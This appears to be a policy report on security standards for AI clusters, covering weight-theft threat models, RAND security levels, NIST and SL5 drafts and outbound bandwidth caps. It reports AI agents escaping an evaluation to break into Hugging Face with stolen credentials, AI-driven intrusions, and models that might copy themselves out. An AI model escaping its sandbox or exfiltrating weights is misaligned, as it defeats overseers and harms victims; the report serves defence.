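# Security Standards for AI Training and Inference Clusters and Their Use in Federal Procurement

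## What AI clusters hold and who might steal it

An AI cluster is a large group of computers that work together to build or run an artificial intelligence model. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs), and a fast internal network links thousands of them. A security standard for such a cluster is a set of written requirements that the operator must meet to keep outsiders and its own staff from stealing or tampering with what the machines hold. The United States government buys AI services from companies that depend on these clusters, and it can make compliance with a standard a condition of the purchase. The standard's requirements should depend on what the cluster holds and who might try to steal it.

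### What the machines hold

A training cluster runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training a large model can take months, and parts fail during that time, so the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which training can resume. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as good as the finished model, so the cluster's storage system needs as much protection as its accelerators.

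An inference cluster runs the finished model to answer customers' requests. It needs no training data, but its accelerators have to hold the model's weights in memory to compute answers, and a company with many customers keeps copies of the weights on many machines. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues noted in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that commercial models have to be available online around the clock, which limits how far an operator can isolate them.

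Both kinds of cluster also run code that contains a company's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, calls this know-how "algorithmic insights". These insights include improvements to a model's architecture and training recipe, techniques that make a trained model more capable at little extra cost, and methods for running it faster or more cheaply.

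### Why security standards start with the weights

Some of these assets are harder to keep secret than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge algorithmic insights "far harder to contain" because they live in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to leak in a casual conversation. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. A weight file, by contrast, is one large digital object that most of its users never need to read in full, and an operator can gather its copies onto a few guarded systems. Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights partly because they thought securing them was difficult but more tractable than securing the other assets.

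Stealing a model's weights is damaging because it gives the thief the results of everything the developer spent on data, computing and research, without repeating the work. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The weights take up terabytes, which is large enough for a defender to notice them leaving. Their size alone would not slow a thief much, because two terabytes cross an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 27 minutes.

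The owner also cannot undo the theft. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes what happens after a developer publishes weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it. The same would be true of stolen weights once the thief shared them. By contrast, the owner of a stolen password or encryption key can cancel it and issue another.

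A thief can also use the model without the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and can delete any filtering code. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a person would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push developers towards caution. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

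How much theft matters depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best openly downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a stolen model's advantage over free ones fades fairly quickly. Nevo and colleagues exclude models whose developers have already published the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing, and they describe a "lively debate" over how much protection the rest need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen training method may be worth more than any single model, because a rival with the chips, data and engineers to use it can apply it to every later model. I think a standard for weights therefore has to define which models it covers, and meeting it will not by itself keep a developer's methods secret.

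### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues wanted to give AI companies and governments a common way to describe how secure a model is. They interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, senior staff at leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats, and compiled 38 ways someone might gain access to model weights. They had evidence of real attacks that used most of these methods. They included a few others based on experts' testimony about operations that never became public, or on a majority view that an attack was coming.

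The routes fall into nine groups, and the first four are ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code, for instance through a zero-day (a software flaw the vendor does not yet know about), use stolen passwords, break the access-control system, or bypass it by finding a less secure copy of the file. The fifth group is specific to AI and includes prompts that trick a system into executing code. The other four are reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, entering the building, tampering with a supplier's product, and bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee. One of the report's examples is a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker remotely control the computer it is plugged into. An attacker often needs only one route to succeed, so strong defences against one group do little to stop attacks from the others.

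The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, to show who could use which route, and pairs each class with a security level.

| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely to thwart these attempts |
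| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely to thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have far less money and skill, but have access | SL3: likely to thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks | SL4: likely to thwart most of them |
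| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

Attackers' budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The claim of protection also weakens at the top level, from "likely" to "could plausibly be claimed". RAND's feasibility scores are for a single attempt, but the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time.

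The levels come from those scores. Experts rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic protections. A defence then belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route that the defence blocks. Nevo and colleagues adjusted these assignments by hand, mostly to add overlapping protections in case one failed. States have routes that no other attackers have, eight according to the report's chapter on attacks and "about a dozen" according to its summary. SL4 therefore requires different kinds of defence from SL3, as well as more of them.

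The scores are least reliable for states, where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed widely about states, especially about how easily states can exploit leaked signals or draw on a stock of zero-days. Nevo and colleagues suspect their estimates are too low because the best operations go undiscovered for years. In 2024 they judged that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from OC5, and that developing the missing defences might take about five years.

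RAND's terms have nonetheless become the common vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, based on the same five classes of attacker. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* made the top level the target for a proposed national programme. Some developers promise protection against attackers in RAND's third class, while others promise nothing in public. But the 2024 report explicitly warns that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard". They describe how strong a defence should be and suggest measures that would roughly achieve it, but they don't specify how an inspector would decide whether a particular cluster had succeeded.

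### Thefts and intrusions so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none of the intrusions described below, all reported in 2026, is known to have involved one. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

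A lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because skilled spies avoid detection and victims may not disclose thefts. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's designs from a staff forum, though not from the systems where it builds its models. Executives told employees and the board that April but did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from press reports such as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

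Insiders are also a risk. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. He allegedly took more than 500 confidential files, some of them about the data centres where Google trains and hosts large models, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reports that he allegedly pasted company files into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Unlike documents, model weights are too large to take out this way, and tight limits on outgoing traffic would make them even harder to steal.

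In another insider case, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Although a microphone could not copy several terabytes of model weights, it could well record a discussion of a training method. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human spying as the greatest threat to algorithmic insights.

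In late October, Cathedral, a young company that sells AI-based hacking and defence to the US government, disclosed that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Its researchers had tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and said the intruders had not reached source code or weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) observes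 that each company has a motive, since an alarming report is good publicity for a security firm. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

Infobae also describes a cheaper attack from July, in which three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI used a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum to reach the company's internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI usage. That budget falls between RAND's first and second classes, but most people would expect such a result from a much stronger attacker. The researchers reached only code, and model weights should be better defended. Still, RAND measured its attackers in people, months and dollars in 2024, and AI agents now do part of the work those people would have done.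 A standard that adopts the five classes should define them by what attackers can do and revise the headcounts often.

Intruders have also come closer to the machines that serve models. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, criminals broke into an outside cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own workload there. Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that they obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include customers' private weights, but Greig does not specify whether it does.

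In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system at the company, which hosts a large share of the world's openly available models. The agents reached internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents were OpenAI models that had gained internet access during an evaluation of their hacking skills. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions and combined stolen credentials with zero-days to run code on its servers. RAND's classes assume that attackers are human and that insiders are employees. This attack started inside a developer's own test, so a standard has to consider traffic that models initiate.

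### The vocabulary of standards and contracts

A security level states a goal, and standards break it down into controls, which are single requirements that an inspector can check, such as two-person approval for copying weights. The US government's main catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts them into families such as access control, physical protection and supply chain risk. Few systems need every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made sets for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding, dropping or tightening controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for RAND's top level, written as an overlay on SP 800-53.

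None of this binds a company until a law or contract requires it. Federal agencies put standard terms, called clauses, into their contracts, and a supplier that ignores one is in breach. Most clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide procurement rules, and the Defense Department adds its own through a supplement, the DFARS. Some clauses include a flow-down, which requires the supplier to put the same term into its subcontracts. AI developers often rent their clusters from cloud companies, so without a flow-down, a clause on weight security would bind the developer but not the company that runs the building and the machines.

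## Where existing security standards fall short for AI clusters

A contract clause on weight security has to refer to some standard, and the simplest choice would be one that companies already follow. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines whether that would work for AI training. It surveys widely used security standards, looking for assumptions about networks and equipment that don't hold in an AI cluster.

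### Six gaps in the common standards

The survey covers four NIST documents: the SP 800-53 catalogue, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, the AI Risk Management Framework, and SP 800-171, a shorter set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government data. It also covers ISO/IEC 27001 (the international standard for managing information security), SOC 2 (an audit report that cloud companies often show their customers), and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

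The analysis is limited to data centres that a single company owns and uses only to train frontier models. This makes the problem simpler because no outsiders share the hardware. The think tank expects the difficulties to multiply once inference, other ownership models and other chip designs are included. Many developers rent their clusters, so the gaps below are probably the minimum a standard has to fix.

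The main finding is that none of these standards was designed for AI training, although they work well in the settings they were written for. The think tank lists six gaps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, by two federal researchers (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes attacks and failures that show the practical effects of most of these gaps.

Network defences concentrate on traffic entering or leaving a site, which firewalls inspect at the boundary. During training, however, most traffic runs between accelerators, which must combine their separate adjustments to the weights before each new step. To do this quickly, the machines use remote direct memory access, which lets one computer read or write another's memory without going through the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the usual inspection points "simply don't exist" in these networks. If an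 intruder controlled one server in the cluster, two terabytes of weights would reach another server in 40 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for such networks, and the transfer would look much like normal training. A firewall could not detect the theft until the data left the site.

An attacker who breaks into the management plane, the systems that control a cluster's machines, can compromise thousands of servers. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on its motherboard that administrators use to monitor the server, restart it and update its firmware (the low-level software built into a component) remotely. The controller works independently of the server's operating system and has its own network. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full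 remote access, and ways to move from the controller into the server. Someone with access to the management network could exploit such flaws on one machine after another. The think tank therefore recommends treating this network as "Tier 0", a label that security teams reserve for systems that control everything else.

Attackers can also hide in firmware. Guo and Tomlinson describe implants in the memory chip that holds a server's start-up code, which survive wiping the operating system and replacing the hard drive. An attacker could plant one after taking over the management controller, or by renting the entire server from a cloud company and leaving the implant for the next customer. The second route is a real concern for rented clusters, though not for the single-owner sites in the think tank's analysis. If nobody clears a GPU's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read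 what remains. Researchers have also shown that Rowhammer attacks, which corrupt memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, can make a model on a GPU much less accurate. Standards usually expect buyers to press their suppliers for better security, but only a few companies make AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage.

Existing standards don't adequately cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Operators save checkpoints often because hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. An intruder who can read the checkpoint storage can steal the model, and one who can write to it can alter a checkpoint so that the cluster resumes training from the altered copy after the next failure. The foundation recommends protecting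 checkpoint storage as strictly as an administrator's own systems. Some newer recovery methods recompute only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed, so the cluster reloads checkpoints less often, but operators still need them for bigger failures.

Attacks on a cluster are hard to detect because monitoring tools designed for office networks may not keep up with its traffic, and hard to respond to because stopping the cluster is expensive. Defective chips sometimes return wrong answers without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption, and this can skew a training run much as sabotage would. A security team that sees odd results has to decide whether to halt the run while it looks for the cause. If a run costs $200 million over 100 days, each day of pause wastes about $2 million. The think tank also found no shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or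 checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to write response plans or compare reports between companies.

Physical attacks matter more when the attacker is a state. The law firm briefing *Data Center Security* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. In October, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until stores had to throw food away. Data centres depend on similar controllers to cool their chips. Governments also shield classified facilities to stop eavesdroppers from reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, but data centre standards rarely recommend enough of this protection for other facilities. Standards for the top security levels have to address it, though a standard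 aimed only at criminals could reasonably leave it out.

Most ordinary security controls still apply to AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation calls many existing families of controls "foundational" and recommends familiar measures such as strict access control, integrity checks, separate management networks and vetting of firmware suppliers. The breaches at Fireworks and Hugging Face also involved familiar weaknesses, including an outside supplier and stolen credentials. The foundation advises starting from SP 800-53's baseline for high-impact systems and recording each control that needs to be adapted or replaced. For instance, an operator that can't inspect traffic between accelerators could restrict who may run code on them.

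### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The federal government had already asked for more specific standards in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". According to the American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2025), the plan gave the lead to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, working with industry. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the plan also encouraged classified computing environments and noted that AI is well suited to processing raw intelligence. The request therefore came at least partly from the government's need to protect its own secrets.

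NIST took its first step towards those standards on 27 July 2026, when it published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, SP 800-239, as a draft. Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They treated the AI data centre as a descendant of the supercomputer because NIST had already studied supercomputer security. In 2024 it published SP 800-223, which divides a supercomputer into four zones and analyses the threats to each. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (SP 800-234, 2025) then adapted SP 800-53's controls to supercomputers. The new draft keeps the four zones and examines what changes when the machine is used for AI.

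| Zone | What it does | What differs from a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains models and runs them | More accelerators per server and rack, more types of chip, faster links between them |
| Storage | Holds datasets, models and checkpoints | Large pools of unstructured data, and more exchange with outside systems |
| Access | Checks users and administrators, and moves data in and out | A gateway also receives requests from customers' applications and passes them to the right servers |
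| Management | Configures machines, schedules jobs and monitors them | Much more logging, detection of unusual activity and compliance checking |

Guo and Tomlinson consider an AI cluster's access zone much more exposed than a supercomputer's, because it takes in customers' requests and data from outside. A cluster that only trains models should therefore resemble a supercomputer more closely than one that serves the public does, and the existing overlay should fit it better. New AI data centres can also be much larger than the largest scientific machines, which makes them harder to monitor.

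The draft has fourteen headings for threats and challenges. Several concern the theft or corruption of weights directly:

- **Insiders.** Employees and contractors may abuse their access, and the draft counts AI agents as insiders too.
- **Shared hardware.** A customer's program may break out of its container or virtual machine and reach a neighbour's data.
- **Training across several sites.** Long-distance links between data centres give attackers traffic to intercept.
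- **Suppliers.** Attackers may tamper with hardware, software, datasets or ready-made models. In December 2022 an attacker planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a widely used AI library.
- **Distillation.** Someone sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a copycat on the answers, without ever touching the weights.

Other headings cover denial-of-service attacks, the quality of training data, privacy law and silent data corruption. Unlike RAND, the draft doesn't rank the threats or tie them to classes of attacker, so a reader can't tell which defences a cluster needs against criminals and which it needs only against states.

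The draft's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and personnel to a related effort. They describe supply chain and insider threats but don't offer a programme for dealing with either. Of the six gaps the think tank identified, physical security falls almost entirely outside the draft.

The advice is general too. It recommends logging users' queries, verifying every request even inside the network, using hardware that can prove which software it has started, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. It mentions that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, which is close to the outbound limit that would slow the theft of model weights, but it gives no figure and doesn't explain when a site should have such a limit. NIST's web page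 for the Guo and Tomlinson draft lists no SP 800-53 control families. An inspector couldn't use the draft as a checklist, and it is presented only as groundwork for later guidelines.

The draft is voluntary for companies, but federal procurement rules could make a final version mandatory for some contractors. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that this happened with SP 800-53, which also began as NIST guidance. The alert also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, customers and model owners, yet puts most of its emphasis on operators. This emphasis would make the document an awkward basis for a contract in which the government buys directly from the model's developer and a cloud company runs the data center.

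Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and no revised or final version had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, NIST worked on the gap in detection and response that the think tank had identified. In October it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its main guide to handling security incidents so that it accounts for AI, and to write related guidance on incidents that involve training data, models and the infrastructure behind them. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, open for comment until 18 December.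 It should give companies more shared terms, but it focuses on attacks against AI agents, so it may add few terms for stolen weights and altered checkpoints.

NIST published its analysis of supercomputer security in 2024 and a draft overlay in May 2025. At a similar pace, a draft overlay for AI data centres would probably not arrive before 2027.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a private group named after RAND's top security level, has gone into more detail. It started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead the Task Force and wrote its draft standard with four colleagues. The Task Force published the draft as version 0.1 in March 2026. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators contributed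 to the technical work. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but state that this doesn't imply endorsement. The acknowledgements show that people who would have to implement the standard helped to shape it, but not that any company has agreed to follow it.

The draft gives three reasons for being an overlay on SP 800-53. High-security organisations already use and trust the catalogue, those that have implemented it can adopt an overlay more easily, and an overlay shows exactly what the top level adds without repeating the rest.

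Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing an organisation's capabilities. Companies can install software and change procedures fairly quickly, but they can't shield a finished building or redesign an accelerator in a few months. The draft notes that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to influence chipmakers before a design is final. It leaves most of the controls in existing high-security baselines to later revisions, which will map the draft to the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified data. A developer that met every requirement in version 0.1 would therefore still fall short of SL5.

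The Task Force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than operate at that level all the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months for the switch. RAND's 2024 estimate that the missing defences might take about five years to develop also points to 2029. Meeting these dates depends on companies starting construction and chip negotiations now, before they know whether they will need SL5.

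AI companies may need SL5 security earlier. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI as expecting to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, companies will probably reach that stage before they reach SL5. Since writing the draft, the team has been building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, with the goal of protecting the companies' core internal operations, according to a profile of a team member by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The draft requires a network with no outside connections, so it doesn't apply to clusters that answer customers over the internet.

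### How the documents compare

NIST also has two broader AI security projects. One is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS), a planned series of overlays. NIST (2025) opened the project with a concept paper that sorts the overlays by how an organisation uses AI. A discussion draft by NIST (2026) covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The project's web page listed no finished overlay in May 2026.

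The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to NIST, its preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that the profile is meant for a broad range of organisations and that the overlays will complement it. As of May 2026, NIST's road map (NIST, 2026) still included another public draft and a workshop before the final version.

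| Document | Scope | Attacker assumed | Level of detail | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, gap analysis | Single-owner clusters that train frontier models | Capable states and skilled insiders | Six gaps and interim recommendations | None |
| Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239 draft | Computing systems for training and inference, without buildings, power, staff or suppliers | Anyone from outside hackers to states and insiders, unranked | Architecture, threats and general advice | Voluntary, though procurement rules could adopt a final version |
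| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft 0.1 | Developers' internal training and research, limited to measures with long lead times | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Individual controls, many with specific technical requirements | Voluntary |
| NIST, COSAiS overlays | Organisations that use or develop AI, sorted by use | Cyber risks in general | Selected SP 800-53 controls | Voluntary and unfinished as of May 2026 |
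| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Almost any organisation affected by AI | Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI | Outcomes and priorities | Voluntary and unfinished as of May 2026 |

The most detailed of these documents covers defence against the strongest attackers, but for a situation that most developers aren't in yet. The documents with government backing apply more widely but don't specify exactly what a cluster operator should build. None has ready-to-use controls for the middle of RAND's scale, where a developer faces organised criminals, insiders and routine state spying while serving customers online.

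### An overlay or a new standard

One way to fill that space is another overlay on SP 800-53. Federal buyers and many of their suppliers already know the catalogue, and procurement rules refer to it. The Defense Department tailors existing controls in this way for the AI systems it buys and develops. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* provides some evidence of how much an overlay could reuse. It estimates that SP 800-53 covers the Cloud Security Alliance's 243 requirements for AI systems at an average of 74.4%, with 198 of them at 65% or higher. These figures are one project's expert judgements of whether the catalogue covers a topic, so a control on network monitoring could score well and still be impossible to apply between accelerators.

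A new standard could start from the way AI clusters work. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that NIST write a dedicated standard with the Defense Department and other agencies. In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 033, a separate specification for computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it includes isolation between users who share an accelerator, decryption tied to particular hardware, recovery of interrupted training and a record of how a model was developed. These requirements partly address several of the gaps that IAPS found. But the specification's main headings are access control, data protection, integrity, auditing, incident response and resilience, which SP 800-53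 also covers, so it had to restate much of ordinary security before adding what is particular to AI.

The overlay approach has limits. Thiergart and colleagues had to put the SL5 draft's requirements for constructing facilities in a separate section, because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for them. The Foundation for American Innovation seems to want both overlays and an AI-specific data centre standard. It recommends overlays as the main route to standardisation but describes its advice as a stopgap until such a standard exists.

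An overlay with a short annex looks like a better choice for a federal contract than a complete new standard. The overlay would reuse the high-impact baseline and name weights and checkpoints as protected assets, and the annex would hold requirements that have no parent control. This approach would take less time and let companies reuse their existing audits. A new standard is also less necessary because four of the six gaps (the management plane, firmware, checkpoints and incident response) mostly call for stricter versions of controls already in the catalogue. The other two, electromagnetic leakage and traffic between accelerators, need more new work.

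Either format can fail if its requirements are vague. *AI Security Priorities* ranks methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh among its most important priorities, and it says the purpose of technical standards is to provide measurable baselines. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a firm that sells security audits. Still, a contracting officer could do little with a clause that only told a developer to "consider" limiting outgoing traffic, whereas an inspector could test a fixed limit in gigabits per second.

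## Isolating the network that holds the weights

The SL5 draft's network design depends on a fixed limit of that kind. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the case in which a capable state gets inside a developer's systems despite every other precaution, and they design the network so that the intruder cannot quickly copy a model out. The outer protected network, called the SL5 Network, is for the developer's research, training and internal use of its models. Inside it are one or more protected networks called weight enclaves, which contain the only machines with direct access to the weights of "covered models". The developer decides which models are covered, so a contract would have to set that threshold itself. Otherwise, a company could avoid the expense by designating no models.

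### From the outside world to the weights

The SL5 Network has no link to the internet or any other outside network, a separation that engineers call an air gap. This stops ordinary remote hacking, because someone abroad can't use a stolen password to log in. It also closes the route that OpenAI's agents took in July 2026, when they reached the internet from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Air gaps can fail, though, and Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways attackers might reach a model.

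A developer also has to bring in training data and software. Under the draft, everything from outside waits in a physically separate staging area while automated tools screen it for poisoned data and malicious code, and people review whatever the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Some malicious code will probably get in, but without an outside connection the attacker will struggle to send it instructions or collect what it steals.

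The weight enclave guards against people and programs already on the SL5 Network. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) happen inside the enclave because they require reading the weights. Someone who takes over a researcher's workstation outside the enclave can send requests to a covered model but can't open its weight files. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly by network, so an intruder in one can't move straight to another. The draft leaves open how separate an enclave must be from its surroundings, including whether its own rack, room or building would be enough.

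Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The machines check the signature before they run a program, and a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the program since the developer approved it. The rule stops an intruder from installing hacking tools and an employee from running an unreviewed script that copies the weights. It does less against a tainted component from a supplier, such as the malicious PyTorch package of 2022, because a developer that missed the problem in testing would sign the component too.

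Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to do much of the research by writing and running code. That code runs outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. The model stays in the enclave, and only its answers cross the boundary. This separation stops a manipulated model from running its own programs next to its weights. They also count models that might try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, although version 0.1 of the draft has no controls specifically for them.

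The SL5 Network can extend to other data centres and remote offices if each meets every SL5 requirement. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw or backdoor in one wouldn't expose the traffic to a spy who tapped the fibre. Each device needs validation to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption modules, though government contractors can obtain stronger devices. If an encryptor breaks, the link should shut down rather than carry unprotected data. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to provide spares so that such a failure doesn't cut off a site.

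An enclave's outgoing connection is deliberately slow, so anything too large for it has to leave on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry under guard. Because no routine bulk transfers cross the network, an intruder can't hide a theft among them. But the drive holds another copy of the data, and Nevo lists extra copies with weaker protection as an attack route. A standard should therefore require the operator to keep the decryption key apart from the drive and to erase the drive after delivery.

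### The outbound limit

The slow connection is the last defence if everything else fails. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave, so an intruder with full administrator rights can't raise it by changing a software setting. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap low enough to make theft impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. The time a thief needs depends on three numbers:

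time to steal a model = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ outbound limit in bits per second

A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the same parameter count for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and Guo and Tomlinson describe one-byte number formats as increasingly common in AI data centres. A thief could first halve the model's size by compressing it to four bits per parameter. Such compression is common, and the accelerators in Microsoft's newest data centres, described in its *Infinite scale* (2025), support four-bit formats directly.

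| Outbound speed | Time to copy the model at one byte per parameter (2 TB) | Time at four bits per parameter (1 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 93 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that weights can be compressed to well below four bits each, so an operator should base its outbound data limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

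A slow connection also gives defenders more time to catch a thief. If the security team has a 2% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, a thief who needs 18.5 days would escape notice about 69% of the time, and one who needs 185 days about 2% of the time. Delay also reduces what the thief gains, because freely available models keep improving.

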